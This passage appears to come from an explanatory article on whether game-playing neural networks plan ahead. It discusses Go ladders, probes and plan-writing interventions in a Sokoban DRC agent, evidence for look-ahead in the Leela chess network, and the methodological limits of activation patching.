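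The timing also makes it unlikely that the network reads the ladder move by move. Each layer has two 3 × 3 convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction. In the study's example, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4. If a breaker is eight rows and eight columns away, the chase takes about 32 moves to reach it. To follow the chase in four layers, the network would have to work through about eight moves per layer, while a signal passed along the diagonal would only have to travel two points per layer.

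Leela Zero also judged ladders much less accurately when they started with a different number of stones already on the board. If it worked through the remaining moves, ladders that started longer should be easier, because fewer moves remain. The researcher suspects that long ladders are rare in the training games because players seldom play them out. That rarity would explain a failure of learned patterns better than a failure of calculation.

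The boundary is also blurred in ladders, because every move is forced and the path follows from the geometry of the first few stones. A network that detects an obstacle on that path has taken account of a later event without representing the moves that lead to it. Placing an attacking stone between the start of the ladder and the breaker could separate the possibilities, since the chase would end at that stone and the breaker would no longer matter. A detector that responds to any defending stone on the diagonal would still predict that the ladder fails, while a network that followed the chase in order would predict that it works. Patching the points along the path one at a time would also make the test more like the one on h4 in chess.

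### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle on a grid with walls, boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and aims to get every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area.

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a network with a grid-shaped memory, in which each square's contents depend on its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and on the memory's previous contents. Most studies examine DRC(3,3), which has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. It runs through all three layers three times before every move, making nine layer updates, and carries its memory over to the next move. Each run through the layers is called a *tick*.

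The DRC network learned by *model-free reinforcement learning*: it played levels, and training adjusted it to earn more reward, without a built-in model of the game to plan with. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. The Leela chess network learned to imitate the results of a search, so any search-like computation inside it could be an approximation of that search. The DRC network had no search to imitate, so if it plans, it learned to do so because planning earned rewards.

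Guez and colleagues already had behavioural evidence of planning. The network solved more levels when it was given extra *thinking steps*, in which it received the first observation several times before it could act. More computation could help a network for many reasons besides planning, so later teams examined its internals.

### Reading a plan from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) network and looked for two facts about each square:

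- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The true answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers took them from completed games. They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's memory. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers stored for one square in one layer and has 160 parameters, so it can hardly compute a route by itself.

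These probes performed far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input hardly improved their accuracy, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. The raw-board baseline is weak, though, because a probe given only one square of the board has no information about the walls around it. A randomly initialised DRC network, like the random network in the chess studies, would control for information that spreads between squares without training.

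The decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In examples on handmade levels, the routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several grow at once. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a different route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the old, longer route. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each behavior occurs.

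#### Better plans with more computation

Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over these ticks. This test has no direct equivalent in the chess network because that network's forward pass has a fixed length.

The researchers also built levels in which a greedy first push seals off a corridor. A box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen. Information can cross the whole board within a single move, because each of the nine layer updates can carry it one square further. The delay therefore suggests a slower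 process, such as extending a route along the corridor.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan was less accurate than usual when these circles began, and it improved faster during them (by 0.96 percentage points per step, against 0.60 at matching times in other games). Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. These results are good evidence that training rewarded the agent for delaying until the plan was ready.

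### Writing a different plan into the memory

To test whether the network uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues changed the memory so that it represented a different plan. The probe for a direction $k$ calculates its score by multiplying the memory at a square by a vector $w_k$. The researchers added this vector to the memory at square $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in others the route of a box. Left alone, the network takes the short route. The intervention had two parts:

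1. On every square of the short route, add the vector for "never", and repeat this at every step.
2. On the first square of the long route, add the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent or box has made that move.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

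| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This result goes further than the chess experiments. Patching h4 makes the knight sacrifice less likely, which could partly reflect general damage. Here the agent still solves the puzzle, in a way the experimenter chose beforehand. The experimenter writes only the first step of the long route, so the network has to supply the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan soon follows the whole long route. The chess experiments include no results from a comparable edit of the 3rd move.

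The control results vary widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the five sets of random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Some arbitrary disturbances of the short route are therefore enough to drive the agent away from it. The box routes in layer 3 provide the clearest evidence, because random vectors rarely worked there.

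Bush and colleagues also tried the second part of the intervention, writing a direction, without the first. Success fell in both types of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Most of the control over the agent's path thus seems to come from marking which squares to avoid. Writing a direction alone is more effective for boxes than for the agent.

### Copying an activation or writing along a direction

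Patching and plan-writing test different things, and each has a drawback. Patching needs a matched second input, and it copies everything that differs at the chosen location. But the copied values come from a real run, so experimenters don't have to assume how the network encodes a move, as they do with plan-writing.

Adding a vector along a probe's direction needs no second input, and the experimenter can choose its content, for example "a box will leave this square to the right". It is also easy to repeat during a game, which is useful in a network that updates its memory after every move. However, the method assumes that the probe found the direction the network itself uses, and a probe learns any feature that predicts the right answer, whether or not the network uses it. The added vector can also change behaviour through a route the network does not normally use, making an unimportant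 direction look important.

The strength of the vector also matters. Bush and colleagues found that a weak vector has little effect and that a very strong one pushes the network into unfamiliar states, where it no longer follows the intended route. Activation patching has no strength to set, because the patched values come from a second run.

When plan-writing has no effect, the direction may be wrong or the change too small. Neither problem can explain a failed patch. An experimenter could use both methods in Sokoban by running the agent with a wall that blocks one route, then copying the memory of selected squares from that run into a run without the wall. If the agent then changed route as it does after plan-writing, the result would depend much less on the probe.

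### The same question on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the handmade levels because most of them require little long-term planning. In their 2024 study they tested about 24,000 cases from a standard set of difficult levels. They also changed the method of writing. If $p$ is the probe's vector and $h$ the network's state at a square, the new state is

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p).$$

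This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero, so that the state no longer favoured the original move. They say they needed this more precise method to see any effect on difficult levels.

| Probe | Accuracy (F1 score) | Average success | Success with at least one alternative |
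|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column counts a case as a success if the intervention could make the network take at least one of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. The researchers added this measure because interventions often failed to make the network push a box into a hopeless position. This is a reasonable explanation for some failures, but the measure also gives each intervention three chances to work.

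The agent probe predicts accurately, but intervening with it has very little effect. This need not contradict the success rates above 90% on the handmade levels, because the interventions were different. Bush and colleagues repeatedly marked a whole route as one to avoid, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the direction at the current square. The weak effect is consistent with the finding that writing a direction alone is much less effective for the agent's path. It would also make sense if the network first plans the boxes' routes and then derives most of the agent's steps from them.

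The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This is far longer than the three to seven moves in the chess studies, although a Sokoban plan does not have to account for an opponent's replies. The network also usually recovered when the researchers stopped writing a worse plan into it, forming and following a better one. They suspect that the surrounding squares still held information that contradicted the inserted plan.

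### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers, some of which may be irrelevant. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for a simpler representation by inspecting each of the 96 channels in the DRC(3,3) network. They found that many channels represent a direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will later move right. Other channels do the same for the agent or combine several directions. The researchers call these *path channels* and classified 59 of the 96 as such.

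They tested the classification by removing what the channels remembered. They set the values that the chosen channels had carried over to zero and let the network recompute them from a single view of the board and the remaining channels. This kept the results of short-term computation but stopped the chosen channels from storing information over several moves. The share of levels solved fell by:

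- 57.6% after the intervention on all 59 path channels;
- 41.3% after the intervention on 37 path channels chosen at random;
- 10.5% after the intervention on the other 37 channels.

Comparing equal numbers of channels shows that the memory in the path channels matters much more for solving levels than the memory elsewhere. A large loss could still occur because the network uses these channels for something besides plans, so the researchers also changed the channels' content and checked whether the agent took a different action.

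| What the experimenter changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction through a probe | 20.7% |

The nearly perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence about planning, because those channels pass the chosen action to the output. The relevant comparison is between the path channels and the probe. The path channels' advantage is large for the agent but small for boxes, where the reported uncertainty ranges overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, but their figures support this much better for the agent probe than for the box probe.

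Some path channels mainly predict the next ten steps, and others predict moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore plan two moves for the same square. Suppose one box must move right across a square, and a second box must later move down across it. A long-term channel holds the downward move until the first box has passed, and then it appears in a short-term channel. The network thus tracks the order of planned moves. In chess, by contrast, the head L12H12 may treat a 3rd move and a 5th move alike.

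### How a route grows and how the network drops it

Since the path channels can be read directly, the researchers could study the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, these weights form small grids called *kernels*, which determine how a value at one square affects its neighbours at the next update. The researchers found what they call *plan-extension kernels*. In simplified form, the process works as follows:

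1. The board activates path channels next to boxes and targets, which creates the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. One set of kernels extends each route forward from a box, and another extends it backward from a target. Each update adds about one square.
3. Other, weaker kernels turn a route by passing its activity to a channel for another direction. Because they are weaker, the network prefers to continue straight on.
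4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route.
5. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the route and erase it, so an alternative can grow.

This is a partial model of the game, because the kernels encode where a box ends up after each push. The chess studies identify which squares and heads matter, but give no comparable account of how the network computes a later move from an earlier one.

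Taufeeque and colleagues call the last step a form of backtracking and tested it in 512 levels. They found moments when a planned square lost more than half of its activity just after a neighbouring square had a negative value, then made that negative value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, including the choice between routes.

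#### Choosing between two routes

When a box has two possible routes, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the box's square. The stronger channel gains and the weaker one disappears. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. This is more direct evidence of competition than the chess experiment with two candidate lines, where one move could gain simply because all move probabilities must sum to one. In the Sokoban network, the planned routes compete before the network produces its move probabilities.

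The earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The later findings partly revise this, since the network can hold two routes at once and select one. Its comparison is still rather crude. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote both into the starting memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when they left the longer route three squares short instead of two.

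So the network does not appear to compare route lengths. It usually picks short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. This counts as search if search is defined broadly as comparing several lines, but the test covers only one artificial level and gives no evidence that the network estimates the full length of each route.

The account also led to a successful prediction about larger levels. The original network solved a simple zigzag level only up to a size of 15 × 15, because activity faded as the route grew. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 strengthened this activity enough for the network to solve sizes up to 25 × 25. Larger factors sometimes made the plan chaotic. Several aspects of the network's behaviour remain unexplained, including what determines when the network switches from one box to another and why moving the agent by one square can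 change the plan.

### Other networks trained on Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points and found similar path channels and plan-extension kernels in them. The result therefore does not depend on a single training run, but all five networks share an architecture that suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and its local updates match the way boxes move.

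Bush and colleagues tested whether planning depends on the repeated ticks. They trained one DRC network with nine layers and a single tick per move, and another with one layer and nine ticks. Probes decoded routes in both networks, and adding vectors for a different route to the activations changed the agent's behaviour more often than adding random vectors did. They had to make the vectors four times as strong in the nine-layer network. Changes to a box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8.

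The researchers also tested a residual convolutional network with 24 blocks and no memory between moves, which is closer in design to Leela Zero. The decoded routes became more accurate over the first ten or so layers, as if the network extended its plan from layer to layer. Yet plan-writing was highly successful in the first layer, before the probes reached their best accuracy. The researchers suggest that a plan is easier to change before it is finished. They present the result as preliminary, but it indicates that a network can form and use a plan in Sokoban within a single forward pass.

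## What a patching effect does and does not establish

A patching effect is a single number, such as the average 1.88 drop in log odds that Jenner and colleagues measured when they patched the 3rd move's target square. It can support four claims about the network, listed here from weakest to strongest for the running example.

| Claim | Supporting result | Rival explanation that survives | Control that would exclude the rival |
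|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the activation at h4 | Patching h4 lowers the log odds of the knight sacrifice far more than patching other squares | The patch creates an unnatural state that disrupts later layers | Copy the h4 vector from a position with an equally small change that leaves the mate intact |
| The activation carries information about the rook's later move | A probe finds the 3rd move's target square, and L12H12 links that square to the 1st move's | h4 holds a fact about the present board | Change the line without changing any present fact about h4 |
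| The network plays the knight to g6 because the line ends in mate | Cutting the links from the 3rd move's square lowers the 1st move's score | A learned pattern scores the move, and the state of h4 is one of its conditions | Test combinations that are absent from the training games, or write a different 3rd move into the activations |
| The network compares this line with others | Patching one of two candidate lines makes the other line's first move more likely | The move probabilities must sum to one | Check whether the move also gains on a third, unrelated move |

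The evidence for dependence is strong. Three studies found the effect, using two versions of the network, although all three patched only from corrupted to clean. There is much weaker evidence that the network compares lines. In their online post, Jenner and colleagues describe how a network could look ahead without doing so, by following one promising line and, if that line fails, picking a move that looks safe. Most of the dispute is about whether h4 holds information about a later move, and whether that information is the reason for the sacrifice.

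### A fact about the present board

Before White moves, three things are already true of h4:

- A white rook stands on the same row, with only White's own knight in between.
- Column h is empty from h5 up to the pawn on h7, and the black king stands behind that pawn.
- No black piece can capture on h4.

A network could combine these facts into one feature, roughly "a rook on this square would attack the king if the pawn left". Suppose it has also learned a mating pattern in which a knight check on g6 is strong when the king is in the corner, the queen covers g8, and some square on the h-file has this feature.

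This account explains the main results without requiring the network to represent the rook moving. The pawn on h6 removes the feature, so patching h4 removes the feature from the clean run and lowers the knight's score. L12H12 carries the feature to g6, so cutting that link also lowers the score. The probe finds h4 because the feature marks it. The weak-model filter doesn't exclude such a pattern.

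#### What the link ablations add

A single rule about column h cannot explain the L12H12 results, because the 3rd move's target differs from puzzle to puzzle. The network would need many patterns, all marking the important square in a form that the same head can read.

The lead author relies mainly on this sharing of mechanisms across positions. The chess player who proposed the pattern explanation accepts that the network contains general circuits, for example to compute whether a piece can reach a square, but thinks learned patterns can build on them, so shared heads do not show that the network works through a line of moves.

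The experiment with piece-movement heads is harder for the present-fact account to explain. It blocked information flowing from the 3rd move's target square to other squares, but not information flowing into that square. In the running example, h4 could still receive information about the column and the king. If h4 only received such information and passed it to g6 through L12H12, blocking h4's outgoing connections in the rook heads should have little effect. But the experiment reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

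This result is consistent with the network computing what a piece would do on its new square. Pattern matching could also explain it if the network assembled part of the pattern on the king's square, or if information travelled to g6 in two rook-like steps via g4.

#### What the probe adds

The probe identifies the right square in most puzzles, but it may do so from a fact about the current position, such as which square would allow an attack.

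An experimenter could make this test harder by adding decoys, choosing positions in which two squares offer similar attacks but only one attack still works after the opponent's reply. A probe that reads only present facts should often confuse the two squares, but one that reads the third move should not.

Patching could test the same point with a different corruption. Suppose e8 is empty and the experimenter puts a black bishop there. Black can now take the knight on g6 with the bishop, so the pawn stays on h7 and the rook on h4 no longer attacks the king. The row, column and attackers of h4 are unchanged. If the vector at h4 encodes only these present facts, copying it into the clean run should have almost no effect. If it encodes the rook's move as part of the line, the bishop should change the vector, and patching it in should lower the probability of the sacrifice. A clear effect would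 be strong evidence against the view that h4 encodes only present facts. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the network could encode the bishop's capture directly at g6.

A network that passed this test could still have learned a larger pattern that includes the bishop as an exception. But its h4 activation would then carry information about a later move, namely whether the rook's move works after the opponent's reply. The reader similarly says that the two explanations differ less in whether the information is present than in "how it got there".

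### Learned pattern or calculation

The reader defines look-ahead as a general procedure of predicting moves, going through the positions that follow, and assessing them. In a fast game, the reader would check that the pattern's conditions hold and then instantly play the knight sacrifice. The reader does not count this as calculating. Calculation takes effort but can find combinations the player has never seen.

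A reader proposed a thought experiment to distinguish pattern matching from look-ahead. It would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, leaving one tactical motif out of the checkmate training but keeping it in the move training. A network that relies on patterns should then predict the right move but miss the forced mate, because its training never labelled that motif as a mate. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the final position and detect the mate there.

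The reader expected almost complete failure. The lead author expected a network to succeed on a narrow missing motif but was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates along the king's home row. He pointed out that two simple outputs built on the same layers might generalise together anyway. Success would therefore not settle the question, but failure on a motif whose moves the network plays correctly would be good evidence for patterns.

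Even if h4 represents the rook's later move, that information need not determine which move the network chooses, as the forgotten puzzles show. The most direct test would be to write a different 3rd move into the network, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban, and check whether the network switches to a 1st move that prepares for the new 3rd move.

Cruz says his results cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. His proposals for future work include using positions unlike the training data and chess with slightly changed rules. Both would test generalisation, which patching on familiar puzzles cannot do.

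### A test with composed chess problems

The reader, who is also the critic who calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term, published a test in September 2024 that uses the value head. If the network finds the first move of a mating line by following the line to mate, the value head should output a very high probability of winning. If it finds the move because the position resembles known ones, that probability could stay moderate or low.

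The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those in ordinary games, so poor generalisation should show up clearly. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 left. In many of these, White is far ahead and only has to find the fastest win, which Leela was not trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten White moves.

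The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. The critic reported three further results:

- It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones.
- Its win probability averaged about 40% for mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% for those it missed.
- Among solved problems with one winning move, the average win probability dropped to zero when White was too far behind in material.

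A player who has seen a forced mate no longer cares how many pieces each side has. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot explain much of the network's success in puzzles, but accepted that look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

#### The lead author's replies

The 2024 paper's lead author suspected that the problems were too hard. He argued that in many of them the network finds the first move partly by "luck", because the move looks natural even to a player who has not seen why it wins. His own study tried to remove such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak model could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected the objection that it would select puzzles on which these networks do badly.

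Some Lichess puzzle results support the lead author's reply. Sandmann and colleagues found an average win probability of 63% in solved puzzles and 21.6% in forgotten ones. That gap is about 41 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the composed mates. The comparison is rough because forgotten puzzles are only one kind of failure and the two sets of positions differ in many ways.

The trend with depth is weaker evidence than it appears. A mate in $n$ takes $2n-1$ moves, counting both players' moves, so a mate in four takes seven. Cruz thinks the network can look ahead about that far, and many of the composed mates may be longer. The critic also suggests that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be inventive. A network that looks ahead three or five moves could therefore show the same trend.

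The low win probabilities are harder to dismiss. They are strong evidence against a general procedure that reliably follows forced lines to their end in unfamiliar positions, but much weaker evidence against look-ahead over a few moves in positions from ordinary games, which is what the patching studies looked for.

The later exchange brought the two sides closer. The critic argued that a network moving from patterns towards a search algorithm must eventually start replacing stored knowledge with a compact procedure, as some small networks do on toy tasks. The lead author thinks Leela is below that point and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He finds it hard to say more exactly where the network falls between a table of memorised answers and a brute-force search with no heuristics. Both therefore expect the network to rely mostly on patterns, and they disagree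 mainly about whether the remaining structure should count as look-ahead.

### How much look-ahead the lead author claims

In the interview with Filan, the lead author said the team would have liked to find a clear search tree inside the network but had to settle for something much broader. He uses "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents specific moves it is likely to make soon and uses them to decide its current move. He said this definition came mainly from what the team could show, not from a careful analysis of which kinds of planning would matter.

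The definition covers at least two algorithms. A network could start from an attractive later move, such as the rook's mate, and look for a way to prepare it. Or it could judge each possible first move by whether good moves can follow it. Only the second is close to what a conventional chess engine does. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

He called look-ahead the only explanation the team could think of for why some small interventions did so much more damage than others, and conceded that excluding every alternative is difficult. His argument relies on the lack of a good rival explanation, so the present-fact account weakens it directly.

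In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, the lead author said that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. He told Filan that he guessed some look-ahead always takes place, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely, but that heuristics often determine the move without it. He also told the critic that look-ahead plausibly accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. Patching on 22,500 selected puzzles cannot test these informal judgements.

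### When other components compensate

The size of a patching effect can also be misleading, even when the claim is only that the output depends on an activation. One cause is *self-repair*, in which later components change in ways that offset part of the damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

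If $D$ is the direct loss and later components restore a share $c$ of it, the experimenter measures only

$$E=(1-c)\,D.$$

If self-repair makes up for a fraction $c=0.7$ of a direct loss of 3, the measured effect is 0.9. Self-repair therefore usually makes measured effects too small and can hide an important component. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

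The 70% figure may not hold for Leela, which has a different design and task. Also, only two layers remain after layer 12 to compensate for a patch there. Still, L13H3 partly backs up L12H12 in forgotten puzzles, so compensation may be why some effects of cutting a single link are small. Compensation cannot explain the large effects on the 3rd move's target.

#### Damage control or a constant counterweight

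The term self-repair suggests that later components react to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were already pulling against the signal. They tested four language models on true and false statements and changed an important internal signal in steps. At $\lambda=1$ the signal has its clean value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at $\lambda=0$ it lies halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

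$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component acts as a counterweight. It opposes the signal in the intact network too, and opposes it less when the signal shrinks. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these shares do not describe whole networks.

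This matters for comparing patching with zero-ablation. Copying a value from the opposite input always moves the signal to $\lambda=-1$, while setting it to zero moves it by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Patching h4 and zeroing the link from h4 to g6 may therefore disturb the network by very different amounts. An experimenter could apply the graded approach to h4 by replacing its clean vector $h$ with

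$$h+k\,(h'-h)$$

for several values of $k$ between 0 and 1, where $h'$ is the corrupted vector. A smooth response would suggest a constant counterweight, and a sudden change would suggest that something switches on or off.

### Redundancy can hide an effect or exaggerate its importance

A patch can have little effect if the network holds a second copy of the information it changes, as in the earlier example where either h4 or h8 was enough to support the sacrifice.

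Redundancy can also make a positive patching result misleading, because a patch can reverse the output even when other carriers hold enough information to preserve it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* analyses this effect in networks that add up signals from several carriers.

Suppose three squares each add 1 to the score of the knight sacrifice in the clean run and subtract 4 in the corrupted run, and the network plays the sacrifice if the total is positive.

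| Intervention | Contributions | Total | Network plays the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Set one square's contribution to zero | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Patch one square from the corrupted run | −4 + 1 + 1 | −2 | No |

No single square is necessary here, because the other two are enough. The patch still changes the move because it removes evidence for the sacrifice and also adds evidence against it. A large patching effect could therefore occur because the patched h4 vector encodes that the attack is blocked, even if the sacrifice doesn't need support from h4.

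Zeroing the link in L12H12 helps with this problem because it removes information without inserting contradictory information. The smaller and less frequent effects of that test may better indicate how much the network depends on the information, although other heads could carry it too. An experimenter could look for duplicate information by patching or removing several squares one at a time and then together.

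### States that no position produces

After a patch in the running example, the vector on h4 comes from a board with a pawn on h6, while the vector on h6 comes from a board without one. Each vector is natural by itself, but probably no chess position would produce both in the same layer.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric reason why mixing causes this problem. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, with $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, and in each case the altered states differed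 from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

A difference between patched and natural states is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it matters if it activates a pathway that natural states never activate. The output may then change as the researcher predicted but for a different reason, or it may change in ways that the chosen measure does not detect.

In chess, the most likely error is an effect that is too large. Later layers may process contradictory information about column h poorly, and almost any disruption lowers the probability of a move that started above 50%. The effect could also be too small if the contradiction happens to activate something that favours the sacrifice.

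The comparison with other squares only partly controls for this, because patching may change h4's vector much more than that of a quiet corner square. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. A fairer comparison would use squares whose vectors change by a similar distance, $\lVert h'-h\rVert$. If h4 still stood out, the size of the change could not explain it.

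*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* builds cases in which researchers know whether an intervention works for the wrong reason, then uses them to score detection methods. A similar test on a small game-playing network with a known algorithm would show how often whole-square patches mislead.

### Patching part of a vector

To change only the information about the rook's move, researchers would have to patch only some directions in the h4 vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching only some directions can produce an effect through a direction the network does not normally use for the task.

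In the smallest example, one number differs between two inputs but no later layer uses it, and a second number is the same for both inputs but would change the output if it varied.

| State | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 0 |
| Input B | −1 | 0 |
| B after patching everything from A | 1 | 0 |
| B after patching only along the diagonal direction | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal direction is $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The values of A and B along it are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$ to B. This changes B's second number from 0 to 1 and alters the output. Patching the whole state has no effect, because both inputs have the same second number.

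The error exaggerates effects, and it favours the hypothesis under test if researchers choose the direction by how well it changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes an example from the study by Makelov and colleagues. In the language task with two names, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

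Comparing a partial patch with a whole patch at the same place can suggest a problem but does not prove there is one. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated by other means also had a larger effect than a whole patch. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of the disputed kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

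The main chess experiments avoid this error because they replace a square's whole vector. The error could occur if an experimenter edited only the direction that a probe uses for the 3rd move. Plan-writing in Sokoban carries a related risk because it adds a probe's vector to the network's memory.

### Averages over puzzles

An average effect can be much larger than the effect in a typical puzzle and much smaller than in the puzzles where the mechanism matters. In the interview with Filan, the lead author said that when an intervention worked, it often lowered a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10% or less.

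Part of the variation may come from the corruptions. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of a replacement depended heavily on which prompt it came from, so they used 15 prompts for each test. The chess studies use only one corrupted position per puzzle, so the choice of corruption may account for some of their zero effects.

Averages can also hide whether different kinds of evidence come from the same puzzles. Jenner and colleagues argue that patching, link ablations and the probe all support look-ahead, and over the whole dataset they do. But the large patching effects could come from one group of puzzles and the large link effects from another. Recording the results for each puzzle would show whether the same positions have large effects from patching the 3rd move's square and from ablating the links, and a correct answer from the probe.
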